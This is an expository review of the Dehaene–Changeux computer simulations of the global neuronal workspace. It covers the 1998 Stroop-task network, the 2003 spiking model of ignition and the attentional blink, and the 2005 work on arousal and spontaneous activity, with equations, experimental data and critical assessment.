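# The Dehaene–Changeux Simulations of the Global Neuronal Workspace

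## The global workspace hypothesis and the 1998 Stroop simulation

According to the global neuronal workspace hypothesis, information becomes conscious when neurons with long-range connections make it available across the brain at once. Stanislas Dehaene, a cognitive neuroscientist, and Jean-Pierre Changeux, a neurobiologist at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, have developed the hypothesis with colleagues since 1998. Between 1998 and 2005 they wrote several computer simulations of small networks of nerve cells to find out whether such a system could work and what traces it should leave in a brain scan. The first network learns a psychological test called the Stroop task.

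### Baars's theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace in his 1988 book *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, before the networks were built. On his account, the mind runs on many specialized processors, circuits that each do one job, such as recognizing a colour, and can run without consciousness. Conscious experience goes with a global workspace, a limited-capacity system that takes in one content at a time and makes it available to all the processors. Baars compared the workspace to a classroom blackboard and to a television station, in passages that the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009) collects. Dehaene (2026) still summarizes the theory in much the same way in his lectures, saying that at any moment a single coalition of processors can send its output to the workspace, which broadcasts it to the rest.

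The design came out of artificial intelligence. Baars (2002) recalls in *The conscious access hypothesis* that Allen Newell and his co-workers had found that specialized programs sharing a common workspace could solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Baars made the connection to consciousness, which Newell's group had not, by comparing matched pairs of conscious and unconscious processes. In *Global Workspace Theory*, Baars (1997) wanted to explain pairs from subliminal priming, practised skills that have become automatic, selective attention, coma and blindsight (the ability of some patients with brain damage to respond to things they say they cannot see).

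Baars's explanation was qualitative and gave little detail about neurons. Changeux and Dehaene point out in *The Neuronal Workspace Model* (2008) that he placed the workspace mainly in the brainstem's reticular formation and parts of the thalamus, and mentioned connections between cortical areas only in passing.

### Processors, workspace neurons and conscious access

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, place the workspace in those cortical connections. They divide the brain into two "computational spaces". One holds the processors, from primary visual cortex up to areas that extract meaning, each with short or medium-range connections that keep its information local. The other consists of workspace neurons, whose long axons link distant processors. Most such axons start in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, so Dehaene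 and his colleagues propose that an area contributes to the workspace in proportion to the share of its pyramidal neurons in those layers, which is high in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the inferior parietal cortex. Because workspace neurons are scattered over many areas, they can bring together information from across the brain even though no single area receives input from all the others.

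The workspace's behaviour depends on two further assumptions. The first is that active workspace neurons inhibit the others, so the workspace holds one content at a time. The second is that workspace neurons send connections back down to the processors, amplifying some and damping others, which determines what enters the workspace.

Five kinds of processor connect to this system. Perceptual circuits supply information about the present state of the world, and long-term memory circuits supply information about the past. Motor circuits, including those for speech, turn the current content into action. Evaluation circuits assign that content a positive or negative value and can maintain or remove it. Attention circuits allow the focus to shift without outward movement.

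The connection to speech matters most for the theory's definition of consciousness. Dehaene and his colleagues want to explain conscious access, the step by which information becomes available for report, memory and decision. In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, Dehaene and Naccache (2001) treat people's reports as the primary data, while allowing that introspection is often wrong about causes. For access, they require that neurons represent the information by actively firing and that those neurons have two-way connections with workspace neurons. For example, a listener can attend to where a sound comes from, but never to the tiny delay between the two ears that the brain uses to locate it, because that cue lies in the lengths of nerve connections.

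The philosopher Ned Block objects that people may experience more than they can report. People who are briefly shown an array of letters say they saw them all, but afterwards they can name only one row. Changeux and Dehaene doubt that anyone could test a distinction between experience and access, and they classify the unreported letters as not yet conscious. A simulation cannot settle this disagreement because it can show only where information goes.

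In the same year, Changeux and Dehaene reviewed the 1998 network's three predecessors in *Hierarchical neuronal modeling of cognitive functions*. The first, for delayed-response tasks, maintained a memory through clusters of neurons that excite each other. The second, for a card-sorting test, tried rules one at a time until a reward stabilized one. The third, for a planning puzzle called the Tower of London, generated moves and evaluated them internally before making them. Changeux and Dehaene had put the rule clusters in the card-sorting network by hand, and they said future models should improve on this.

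### The Stroop network

John Ridley Stroop described the basic effect in 1935. When a colour word is printed in ink of a different colour, such as RED in green, people read the word easily, but naming the ink is slow and takes effort. LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing* explains that reading is far better practised, so it dominates unless top-down control supports the weaker process. The task suited Dehaene and his colleagues because they wanted to explain what causes mental effort, which has little to do with how much computation a task needs. Subtracting 9 from 37 takes effort, for example, even though it needs far less computation than vision, which feels effortless.

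The network has four input units for colour words, four for ink colours, and four naming units for the spoken responses. Each unit represents roughly 100 real neurons. Each word unit and each colour unit connects to its matching naming unit, and the connections from the word units are stronger, to reflect a lifetime of reading. The workspace units sit above these, together with a reward signal and a vigilance signal (the general level of arousal).

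An excitatory unit treats its inputs in two different ways. Ascending input, S_asc, is the weighted sum of what arrives from lower units and from neighbours, and it carries the content. Descending input, S_desc, comes from higher units and works like a volume control. The unit's activity is

S = sigmoid(S_asc × F(S_desc)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function F rises smoothly from 0 to 2, and F(0) = 1, so a unit that receives no descending signal processes its input normally. A positive descending signal can nearly double the input, and a negative one can reduce it to almost nothing. Long-range connections are all excitatory, so the workspace suppresses a unit's input by exciting a "gating" inhibitory unit, which reduces that input.

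The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose the word unit receives an input of 3 and the colour unit an input of 2. When the workspace is silent, F is 1 for both, so their activities are 0.95 and 0.88 and the word unit is more active. If the workspace then sets F to 0.3 for the word and 1.8 for the colour, the products become 0.9 and 3.6 and the activities 0.71 and 0.97. The colour unit is now more active, although the stimulus and the ascending connections have not changed. The word unit still stays fairly active. Even with F at 0 the formula gives 0.5, so gating alone never silences a unit. Silencing one requires inhibition from rival units strong enough to push S_asc below zero.

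Learning follows a reward-modulated Hebbian rule. (A Hebbian rule changes a connection according to the activity of the two cells it joins.) After each response the weight between two excitatory units changes by

Δw = ε × R × S_pre × (2 S_post − 1),

where ε sets the speed of learning, R is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, and S_pre and S_post are the activities of the sending and receiving units. After a correct answer, a connection from an active sender grows if the receiver was above 0.5 and shrinks if it was below. An error reverses both changes. Weights stay between 0 and 7.

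Vigilance (V) acts as a descending signal on every workspace unit. A correct answer lowers it by 0.1V, and an error raises it by 0.5(1 − V). If V starts at 0.2, one error raises it to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. It then takes ten correct answers to bring V back down to about 0.21 (0.6 × 0.9^10).

Errors also weaken the workspace's current pattern of activity. Each excitatory connection in the workspace has a temporary multiplier. An error halves the multiplier if both units it connects were active above 0.5; in all other cases the multiplier recovers a fifth of the way back to 1. One error takes it from 1 to 0.5, and two correct answers then raise it to 0.6 and 0.68. Two errors in a row take it to 0.25. A pattern that keeps producing wrong answers loses the mutual excitation that sustains it, and another can replace it. Dehaene and his colleagues suggest a molecular basis in receptors that a diffuse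 reward chemical shifts into or out of an unresponsive state.

### Two hundred trials

The published run has 200 trials. In the first 20, the network names colours with no word present, then names words printed in a conflicting ink. It succeeds at both of these routine tasks without the workspace. In the second task, the stronger word connections activate the right name first, and inhibition between rival units suppresses the other.

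After trial 20, the reward switches without warning to naming the ink colour. The network continues to name the word and makes a string of errors. Vigilance jumps, and workspace units activate in patterns that change from trial to trial. This search lasts about 30 trials, as patterns that lead to the wrong name lose their support until a stable one remains. The stable pattern excites the colour units and the gating inhibitors of the word units, and strong connections among its members keep it active between trials. In repeated simulations with different random wiring, a pattern of this type appeared every time, after roughly 5 to 50 trials, though the units in it differed.

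In the next phase, termed "effortful execution", the workspace stays active even on trials where the word matches the ink colour. After a run of correct answers, vigilance falls and the workspace becomes inactive. An error follows immediately and reactivates the workspace at full strength. Meanwhile, the Hebbian rule slowly strengthens the colour-to-name connections and weakens the word-to-name ones. The runs of correct answers without workspace activity get longer, until the processors handle the task by themselves and the workspace stays inactive.

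That last step is somewhat questionable because the network makes ink naming automatic partly by weakening its reading habit, whereas people who practise the Stroop task can still read. Dehaene and his colleagues did not report switching the network back to word naming afterwards, which would have shown how much reading fluency it had lost.

In a variant of the task, the network has to respond after the stimulus has disappeared. Workspace and processor units excite each other, which keeps the content active for a while without input. Even plain colour naming needs the workspace when the response is delayed.

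From these results, Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux derived a profile for brain imaging. Areas rich in workspace neurons should be quiet during routine tasks, switch on abruptly when a new task arrives, vary during the search, stay high during effortful work, fade with practice and return after an error. They matched the profile to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Most of the evidence they cited already existed, so the match barely tested the model. A 2006 scanning study by Landmann and colleagues, which Changeux and Dehaene describe in their later review, was a better test. Participants worked out a hidden four-key sequence by trial and error. Prefrontal, parietal and cingulate activity surged during the search and collapsed once they were only repeating the sequence.

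### Did the network find its own rule?

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux claim that their network improves on earlier models because it learns the Stroop task without prewired units that code for the task's rules. The earlier models they had in mind included their own card-sorting network and the standard account of the Stroop task, which Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland published in 1990. The 1990 model has two "task demand" units, one for naming colours and one for reading words, and the modellers switch on whichever the task requires. The 1998 network does differ in this respect, since nobody switches on a unit for it and it has only the reward to go by.

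However, much of the solution is built into the wiring. Each processor connects to the workspace in patches. It is likely to contact units in one region, with the probability falling off along a bell curve, and to receive connections back from the same region. The workspace is therefore bound to contain one patch that can amplify colour and another that can suppress words. Dehaene and colleagues call this patchiness the crucial factor because it ensures that suitable sectors exist before learning begins. Learning then selects one of the available solutions and strengthens it. Colours and words also arrive on separate sets of units, so the network never has to learn that ink colour is a dimension worth attending to.

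In *Prefrontal Cortex and Flexible Cognitive Control* (2005), Rougier, Noelle and colleagues criticised most models of cognitive control for still relying on representations hand-coded for a particular set of tasks. The prefrontal units in their own network began with random connections and, through training on four tasks, came to represent whole dimensions such as shape or size. The network then answered correctly for about 85% of stimuli it had not seen in the task being tested. Training on only two tasks produced more than four times as many errors. The 1998 network learned one rule for four colours and had no comparable test on new material. The 1998 paper lists the variety of initial wiring needed for several tasks as an open problem. Its claim is true of labelled rule units, but the patchy wiring leaves the bigger question of where rules come from mostly unanswered.

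### Consciousness or effort?

In the 1998 paper, Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux restrict the model to features typical of effortful tasks and say that it does not fully describe a conscious workspace. Dehaene and Naccache separately link effort to consciousness. They observe that planning a new strategy, controlling it and correcting its errors always come with a feeling of mental effort, which automatic processing lacks. They suggest that effort can therefore serve as a marker of conscious processing.

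Dehaene and Naccache's best evidence is a Stroop experiment in which Merikle, Joordens and Stolz showed people the word GREEN or RED before a coloured target, with word and target conflicting on 75% of trials. People who could see the word learned to expect the opposite colour, and became faster when word and target conflicted. When a mask hid the word, this did not happen, and the ordinary Stroop effect remained. They also predicted that an unseen stimulus cannot itself change top-down control from one trial to the next.

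Several experiments have challenged this prediction. *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition* describes an experiment in which hidden primes could signal either "respond" or "hold back", varying from trial to trial. Unseen "hold back" primes slowed people down and made them withhold more responses. *Consciousness and cognitive control* reviews experiments in which hidden cues helped people prepare for one task or another. In *Comparing the Neural Correlates of Conscious and Unconscious Conflict Control*, Jiang, Bailey and colleagues (2016) scanned 24 people during a masked Stroop task and found that seen and unseen primes both activated dorsolateral prefrontal, medial frontal and posterior parietal cortex. Some of the hidden primes in this literature may have been partly visible, and *Conscious and unconscious processes in cognitive control* warns that some studies were probably too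 small to detect this. Even so, activity in these regions during a conflict task looks like weak evidence that the person is conscious of the conflict.

A more basic difficulty is that the simulation models effortful control, and treating it as a model of consciousness requires a separate argument linking the two. On routine trials the network names the colour correctly while its workspace is inactive. This inactivity fits the lack of effort but fits poorly with conscious access, because a person who easily names a red patch still sees the red and can say so. The network also never receives a stimulus it might miss, since every input arrives at full strength, and it can only answer with one of four colour names. When word and ink conflict, the workspace changes which name the network produces, but no output distinguishes seeing the stimulus from seeing nothing.

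Dehaene and colleagues named other limitations of the model. It treats workspace neurons as interchangeable, though real ones probably form nested, specialized circuits. It has no mechanism for detecting novelty and no representation of itself. Its units represent average firing rates rather than individual spikes, and it has no thalamus. Ten years later, Changeux and Dehaene wrote that they had not found a way to model tasks like this one with detailed spiking neurons. They built separate simulations of perception that were much closer to real physiology, but these covered only part of the workspace and did not include task learning.

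## The spiking network, ignition and the attentional blink

To study how a stimulus becomes conscious, Dehaene and Changeux needed a network in which a stimulus could fail to get through, which the Stroop network did not allow. They also needed to be able to compare the network's activity with brain recordings millisecond by millisecond. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) had already presented a simple simulation of subliminal and visible stimuli. In 2003 Dehaene, his doctoral student Claire Sergent and Changeux published a network of spiking neurons. Sergent's thesis, *Dynamique de l'accès à la conscience* (2005), reprints that paper along with the experiments on people that tested it.

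The 2003 paper starts from a list of brain signals proposed as markers of conscious perception. They include sustained activity in the primary visual cortex (V1), joint activation of parietal, frontal and cingulate areas, fast "gamma" rhythms of roughly 20 to 100 cycles a second, and a late brain wave called the P300. Researchers often treated these findings as incompatible, but Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux suspected that they all reflect one event, in which the brain briefly settles into a state of global activity. With a network of realistic neurons, they could test whether one mechanism produces several of the signals. Changeux and Dehaene later described their general aim as building minimal models that connect molecules, neurons, physiology and behaviour, and make testable predictions at each level.

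### From one neuron to four areas

Each neuron in the network is an "integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs as a voltage and fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, use the same equation for the voltage V as the 2003 paper:

C dV/dt = −g_Leak(V − V_Rest) − ΣI

C is the membrane's capacitance, which determines how quickly V responds to a current. ΣI is the sum of the eight currents that follow the leak in the table below. Because of the minus signs in the equation, a negative current raises V. When V exceeds −48 millivolts (mV), the neuron sends a spike to the neurons it connects to. V then drops to −80 mV and stays there for 4 milliseconds.

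| Term | Source | Effect on the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| g_Leak(V − V_Rest) | Leak through the membrane | Pulls V back towards its resting value of −67 mV |
| I_NaP | Persistent sodium current | Raises V, and grows as V rises |
| I_KS | Slow potassium current | Lowers V after a short delay, so that V oscillates at gamma frequencies |
| I_GABA | Inhibitory neurons | Pulls V towards −70 mV |
| I_AMPA | Excitatory neurons in the same column or the area below | Raises V quickly and briefly |
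| I_NMDA | Excitatory neurons in higher areas | Raises V slowly, and more strongly if V is already high |
| I_SRA | The neuron's own recent spikes | Lowers V, so that a neuron tires as it fires |
| I_input | The stimulus | Raises V in thalamic neurons at the lowest level |
| I_neuromodul | Arousal systems deep in the brain | Raises V in all neurons; this is the model's vigilance setting |

Suppose that only the leak and the arousal current are active. The leak conductance is 0.1 mS/cm², and the arousal current in the 2003 simulation is about −1 μA/cm². V then settles where the two currents balance, at −67 + 1/0.1 = −57 mV. This is 9 mV below the threshold, and the remaining depolarization has to come from the neuron's own oscillation or input from other neurons.

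The distinction between AMPA and NMDA receptors matters most for what follows. Both respond to the transmitter glutamate, but an AMPA current fades with a time constant of 2.4 milliseconds and an NMDA current with one of 40. The NMDA current also depends on the receiving neuron's voltage, through the factor

m_NMDA(V) = 1/(1 + 0.280 e^(−V/16.1)).

At the resting voltage of −67 mV this factor is about 0.05, and at −50 mV it is about 0.14. The factor nearly triples, but the driving force on the current is smaller at −50 mV, so the current roughly doubles. The same top-down signal therefore has about twice the effect on a neuron that sensory input has already brought close to firing.

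The neurons form thalamocortical columns. Each column has three cortical layers and a matching section of the thalamus, the relay through which most sensory signals reach the cortex. Each of these four parts contains 20 excitatory and 10 inhibitory neurons. Each possible connection exists with a probability of 60%. Signals enter through the thalamus, pass to the middle layer, then to the upper and lower layers, and return from the lower layer to the thalamus. Inhibitory neurons act only within their own layer, and they inhibit rival columns in the same area five times as strongly as their own.

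The network has four levels, A to D, each with two columns, one for each of two possible stimuli. It contains 960 neurons in total. A and B represent perceptual areas, while C and D represent the temporal, parietal, frontal and cingulate areas where the theory expects most workspace neurons. Bottom-up connections run from each level to the next through AMPA receptors, with a delay of 3 milliseconds. Top-down connections run from each level to every level below it through NMDA receptors. Their delays range from 8 milliseconds between neighbouring levels to 14 milliseconds from D to A. Top-down connections are twice as strong between columns for the same stimulus as between columns for different ones. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux present this division between receptors as one possible design, though Klatzmann (2025) also gives the balance between the two receptors a central role in a large-scale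 model of the cortex.

### How a stimulus ignites the network

In an isolated column, neurons stop firing at an elevated rate as soon as the stimulus ends because the internal loops are too weak to keep them active. The full network responds similarly to a very brief stimulus, with a short pulse that travels up from A towards D and dies out.

A longer or stronger stimulus activates the higher areas enough for them to send excitation back down, which supports the activity that drove them. All four levels then fire together for 200 to 300 milliseconds. Dehaene and Changeux call this ignition. The firing of neurons in area A therefore peaks twice, first with the upward wave and again when the top-down signals return.

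During ignition, inhibition spreads to the columns for the other stimulus. Their voltage falls and their spontaneous oscillations stop, particularly in C and D, so only one stimulus can occupy the higher areas at a time. Ignition ends because each spike slightly increases the adaptation current I_SRA, which eventually overcomes the neurons' excitation of one another. When Dehaene and Changeux switched this current off, the activity continued almost indefinitely.

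Stimuli that crossed the threshold and lasted up to 230 milliseconds all produced about 230 milliseconds of neural firing. With longer stimuli, the firing lasted as long as the stimulus. Dehaene and Changeux compare this with an experiment by Robert Efron, whose observers judged all flashes below a certain length to last about 130 milliseconds. The two curves have a similar shape, but Dehaene and Changeux acknowledge that local processes in the visual system might explain Efron's result without any global loop.

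To find out what ignition depends on, they disabled the top-down connections. The first peak survived but the second disappeared, and firing again lasted only as long as the stimulus. Weakening the connections raised the minimum stimulus duration needed for ignition, until no stimulus could produce it. Because a single column cannot sustain its own activity, this result nearly follows from the design. But it leads to a testable prediction about brains. If researchers cooled or inactivated an animal's association cortex while recording from its visual cortex, the early peak should survive and the late one should shrink. Dehaene and Changeux expect that such an experiment might only raise the threshold for ignition, because brains have many top-down loops that nobody could block all at once.

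### Simulating the attentional blink

In an attentional blink experiment, people look for two targets, T1 and T2, in a rapid stream of items. They often miss T2 if it appears about 200 to 500 milliseconds after a T1 they identified. The standard psychological account, by Marvin Chun and Mary Potter, has two stages. Many items can pass through an initial perceptual stage together, but a later stage handles one at a time, and while T2 waits, the next item may erase it. The model did not specify which neurons carry out these stages.

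The network offers a possible mechanism for the attentional blink. The two targets, T1 and T2, have separate assemblies in areas A and B that do not inhibit each other, because the blink also occurs between targets in different places and even between a sound and an image. The assemblies do inhibit each other in areas C and D. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux stimulated T1's thalamic neurons for 40 milliseconds and gave T2 a similar pulse between 0 and 400 milliseconds later. About 80 milliseconds after T1's first burst, top-down signals produced sustained firing in T1's assembly and suppressed T2's neurons in C and D.

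The network's response to T2 depended on when T2 arrived. When both targets arrived at once, T2 produced sustained firing. At delays of 100 and 150 milliseconds, it normally activated A and B but failed to ignite C and D. In the published example with a delay of 250 milliseconds, T1's activity had faded and T2 ignited the whole network.

These delays are too short to match human data. In the group's own experiment, people's ratings of T2 were lowest at a delay of about 260 milliseconds, when the simulated T2 was already reaching the workspace. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux attribute the mismatch partly to the model's transmission delays, which were extrapolated from monkey visual areas and should be longer between distant areas of the human brain.

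The network also has no separate mechanism for very short delays. Sergent's thesis describes experiments in which Potter and colleagues showed people two words, one after the other. At a delay of 50 milliseconds, people reported the second word better than the first, and at about 100 milliseconds they reported both well. Potter and colleagues suggest that the first target opens an attentional window of a little over 100 milliseconds that lets both targets in together. In the network, T2 escapes the blink when it is presented at the same time as T1, because T1 has not yet ignited. By a delay of 100 milliseconds T2 is blocked, although Potter's participants could still report both words.

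As a control, Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux set the delay at 100 milliseconds and either removed the top-down connections, halved their strength, or kept only those between neighbouring levels. In every case T2's activity reached C and D and the blink vanished. However, they count T2 as reportable whenever its neurons fire strongly in C or D, and the 2005 run shows that this firing cannot sustain itself without any top-down connections. So by the theory's definition, neither target would reach consciousness in a network with no top-down connections, even though the measure shows no blink.

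### Which brain signals does it reproduce?

Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux compare the simulation mainly with event-related potentials, the small voltage waves that scalp electrodes record after a stimulus. Edward Vogel and colleagues had found that a blinked T2 still produces the early visual waves P1 and N1, as well as the N400, a wave associated with meaning, but no P300. In the simulation, T2's peak firing is the same at every delay in A and B but drops temporarily in C and D. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux therefore match the three preserved waves to the upward pass and the P300 to ignition. Gamma power and the correlation between distant T2 neurons also fall during the simulated blink.

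This agreement is qualitative. The network produces firing rates, so matching them to scalp voltages requires assuming which areas generate which waves. The N400 fits poorly because it peaks around 400 milliseconds after a word, long after the simulated upward pass has ended.

By 2003 no one had recorded single neurons during the blink, so Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux compared their simulated neurons with recordings from monkeys performing other tasks. On seen trials, the simulated neurons in A show an unchanged first peak followed by a small late increase, as V1 neurons do in experiments on attention. Those in B also show a slightly larger first peak, as neurons in the frontal eye field (a frontal area that helps to direct the eyes) do in a masking experiment. They regard this early difference as a by-product of sorting trials by outcome, which selects those in which background activity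 happened to favour the stimulus. In their view, that background activity is not part of what the person perceives.

### Is the blink all-or-none?

The simulation also produced a result that nobody had looked for in people. At a fixed delay, T2 evoked either strong or weak activity in area D, with little in between, depending on fluctuations in the network before the stimulus. If the brain works this way, the smooth drop in average performance during the blink comes from averaging trials on which people saw T2 fully with trials on which they missed it completely.

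Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux tested this prediction on ten French speakers aged 20 to 25 and included the result in the 2003 paper. Sergent and Dehaene published the full experiment in 2004. Letter strings appeared one after another, each for 43 milliseconds with a 43-millisecond gap. T1 was XOOX or OXXO. T2 came 86 to 688 milliseconds after T1 and was a French number word such as CINQ on half the trials and a blank on the rest. A scale appeared 215 milliseconds after T2 began, which left little time for participants to see the word and forget it. They moved a cursor to one of 21 positions between "not seen" and "maximal visibility", then reported T1's middle letters.

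Average visibility was 73% at the shortest delay, fell to 51.5% at 258 milliseconds and rose to 80% at 688. At 258 milliseconds the ratings peaked at both ends of the scale, with 21.7% at zero and 21.4% at the maximum. Sergent and Dehaene modelled the ratings at each shorter delay as a combination of the ratings for words at the longest delay and the ratings for blanks. The combination explained more than 91% of the variance at each of these delays.

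The 2003 paper says that participants "almost never used intermediate cursor positions", which is somewhat too strong. More than half of the ratings at 258 milliseconds fell between the two extremes, as did about half the ratings for clearly visible words at the longest delay. Blanks had an average rating of 7%, so if the 51.5% average at 258 milliseconds came from an exact mixture of trials rated like blanks and trials rated like those at the longest delay, about 61% of the words must have been seen, because (51.5 − 7)/(80 − 7) ≈ 0.61. Since 49.3% of ratings at the longest delay were at the maximum, about 30% should have been at the maximum at 258 milliseconds, but only 21.4% were. This rough calculation suggests that words seen during the blink may have looked slightly less clear than words seen outside it. A uniform loss of clarity would still not easily explain the two-peaked pattern.

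To test whether people simply prefer the ends of a scale, Sergent and Dehaene showed ten other participants a single masked word for between 14 and 86 milliseconds. The ratings formed a single peak that moved gradually up the scale as the duration increased. A third experiment, with ten people, varied the duration of T2 within the blink procedure. When the word lasted 57 milliseconds and the delay was short, the ratings had one peak at zero and another at about 65%. Participants therefore used the middle of the scale for words they partly saw, but rated other words shown under the same conditions as completely unseen.

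The masking control rules out a simple response bias but creates a difficulty for the theory. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux predicted a sudden transition in brain activity as any stimulus gradually becomes more visible, but in the control, visibility seemed to grow smoothly with duration. Sergent and Dehaene reply that a longer exposure lets more content through, since participants described seeing first a few features, then letters, then the whole word. They also point to a possible jump between 29 and 43 milliseconds. Sergent's thesis cites a later masking experiment with digits, by Antoine Del Cul and colleagues, that found a discontinuity. If the reply is right, ignition is all-or-none but the amount of content it makes available can vary, and a single visibility scale mixes the two.

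Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene next recorded event-related potentials in a simplified version of the blink task and compared seen with unseen T2 words. The early P1 and N1 waves were intact for unseen words. The recordings began to diverge between about 180 and 270 milliseconds after T2. Later waves, including the P300's two components, P3a and P3b, followed the two-peaked distribution of the ratings. Dehaene (2026) still uses these results in his lectures and predicts that when two tasks interfere with each other, only the late part of the brain's response should be delayed or collapse.

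This is good evidence that the blink leaves early vision largely intact and disrupts a later stage. It is weaker evidence that the late waves are conscious access itself, because participants also had to remember each word long enough to rate it. An experiment by Vogel and Steven Luck, which Sergent also reviews, supports the idea of a bottleneck, because T2's P300 was delayed but did not disappear when no mask followed T2. The simulation has no masks and only cuts T2's input short, so it cannot show how the same bottleneck delays the P300 when T2 is unmasked and eliminates it when T2 is masked.

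### Attention and a rival explanation

Maia and Cleeremans (2005), in *Consciousness*, identify a larger omission in the blink network. Its only top-down influence is activity left over from the previous stimulus, whereas in the models of attention and working memory they review, the prefrontal cortex holds the current goal and continuously favours stimuli that match it. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux accept that the network needs attentional biases. For example, the blink largely disappears when people are told to ignore T1, but the network processes T1 the same way every time.

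The simulation is weaker as an account of attention because nothing in the network marks T1 as a target. A distractor with its own column would presumably ignite and block T2 as well, whereas people in real experiments watch many distractors without each one causing a blink. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux suggest adding the task-switching mechanism from the Stroop network, but they did not combine the two models. The duration of the simulated blink also depends mainly on connection strength and how quickly neurons tire, so the model has no obvious way to explain Shawn Green and Daphné Bavelier's finding that training on action video games shortens the blink.

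*Good vibrations, bad vibrations*, an article on brain rhythms in the blink, explains why Fell and colleagues proposed a rival theory that places the problem earlier. The blink is strongest when T2 follows T1 by about 300 milliseconds, and T1's P300 peaks about 400 milliseconds after T1 appears. If the process behind T1's P300 causes the interference, it must affect T2 about 100 milliseconds after T2 appears. Event-related potentials show no impairment that early, so Fell and colleagues suggested that T1 suppresses T2's early gamma response, which they think the brain needs to select and identify a target.

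On the workspace account, T2 passes through early processing normally and then loses a competition in higher areas, whereas Fell and colleagues propose that T2 is already at a disadvantage when the brain should be selecting it. Fell and colleagues accept that the P1 and N1 waves survive, and the workspace simulation also produces a general drop in gamma activity, so neither finding distinguishes the two accounts. A better test would compare gamma activity in perceptual areas about 100 milliseconds after seen and missed T2s. Fell and colleagues expect a clear loss there for missed T2s, while under the workspace model most of the difference should appear later and in higher areas.

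## Spontaneous activity, wakefulness and inattentional blindness

In the blink simulation, a first stimulus kept a second one out of the higher areas. In their 2005 paper, Dehaene and Changeux investigated whether the network's own activity could also keep a stimulus out. They kept the four-level design of the 2003 network and mainly varied the arousal current that sets its vigilance. In a real brain, systems in the brainstem, hypothalamus and basal forebrain set vigilance by releasing substances such as acetylcholine and noradrenaline into the cortex and thalamus.

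The current runs from 0 to −2 μA/cm², and more negative values mean more excitation, so a network at −1.2 is more vigilant than one at −0.8.

### How the network wakes up

With little arousal current, a single simulated neuron rests at about −63 mV. At about −1.1 μA/cm², its voltage suddenly begins to oscillate at 30–35 Hz. As the current strengthens, the frequency rises slowly to 40–45 Hz, while the amplitude grows from zero until, at about −1.7 μA/cm², the peaks reach the firing threshold and the neuron spikes.

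This is a Hopf bifurcation, a point at which a steady state gives way to a rhythm. Just past the critical current I_c, the amplitude A of the rhythm follows

A ∝ √(|I| − |I_c|).

A current 0.04 above the critical value therefore produces oscillations twice as large as a current 0.01 above it. Their power, which is proportional to A², increases linearly with current above the critical value.

In a column of 120 neurons, the oscillations begin at about −0.8 and the spikes at about −0.9. The thresholds are lower because the neurons differ slightly in their sodium and potassium conductances, and the most excitable ones start first. Once neurons spike, they synchronize for 100 to 150 milliseconds at a time.

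Dehaene and Changeux checked that this rhythm did not depend on neurons that oscillate by themselves. They removed the two currents responsible for those oscillations and made each neuron's firing threshold vary at random. A single neuron then had no preferred frequency, but a column still settled at 40–45 Hz. The rhythm came from delays in the column's wiring. Activity takes about 25 milliseconds to travel from the thalamus through the cortical layers and back, which gives about 40 cycles a second.

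Dehaene and Changeux suggest that this transition explains why waking up seems both gradual and sudden, because the fast rhythm grows smoothly in strength but its frequency appears all at once. A rival model of anaesthesia by Steyn-Ross and colleagues predicts a jump in the power of the brain's electrical activity, so careful recordings around the moment of waking could distinguish the two models. This would be difficult because the Hopf model predicts almost no fast activity near the threshold. The simulation also leaves out the large slow waves that a sleeping cortex produces, and its network is quiet below the threshold.

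### Vigilance and the threshold for ignition

Vigilance also determines how long a stimulus must last to ignite the network.

| Arousal current (μA/cm²) | Activity without a stimulus | Shortest stimulus that ignites the network |
|---|---|---|
| Much weaker than −0.6 | None | None, however long or intense |
| −0.6 | No spikes or gamma oscillations | Over 30 ms |
| −0.8 | Gamma oscillations begin | 15 ms |
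| −1.0 | Oscillations and low firing rates | 5 ms |

Dehaene and Changeux write that the threshold is "lowered" to 15 milliseconds at −0.8, but this is higher than the 5 milliseconds they give for −1.0. "Lowered" is probably a slip, because everywhere else they say that the threshold falls as vigilance increases.

Arousal brings neurons closer to firing and increases their response to a given input. In a single column, the effects of arousal and stimulus roughly add up. In the full network, loops between areas amplify these effects, so a small change in arousal can determine whether a stimulus ignites all four levels or dies out.

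At −0.6 the network is silent until a stimulus arrives, but a long enough stimulus can ignite it. Dehaene and Changeux tentatively compare this to the minimally conscious state, in which patients with brain damage respond to their surroundings only intermittently. The result is hard to reconcile with their claim that external stimuli need a minimum of spontaneous activity to get beyond the first perceptual stages. In the simulation, stimuli need a minimum arousal current, and spontaneous activity appears only at a higher current. The journal's plain-language summary, *Assessing Consciousness* (2005), merges these two thresholds into one.

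The relation between arousal and threshold implies that sleep deprivation should raise the minimum exposure someone needs to see a masked image, and that nicotine, which mimics acetylcholine, might lower it. Dehaene and Changeux also predict that nicotine would partly restore the threshold in people with schizophrenia, who need longer exposures than others to see masked stimuli.

### The same stimulus a hundred times

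To study the role of chance, Dehaene and Changeux presented the same 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times with the arousal current at −0.9. The first wave of firing travelled up the network on most trials, often as far as area D. The second wave, which depends on top-down signals, was either strong or almost absent. The distribution of firing rates in area A between 75 and 225 milliseconds after the stimulus therefore had two peaks.

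They then compared trials with more than 40 spikes a second in this period against trials with fewer than 15. The average voltages in area A were almost identical until about 110 milliseconds after the stimulus, then diverged sharply. Leaving out the trials in between makes the split look cleaner, but the two peaks are also present when all trials are included.

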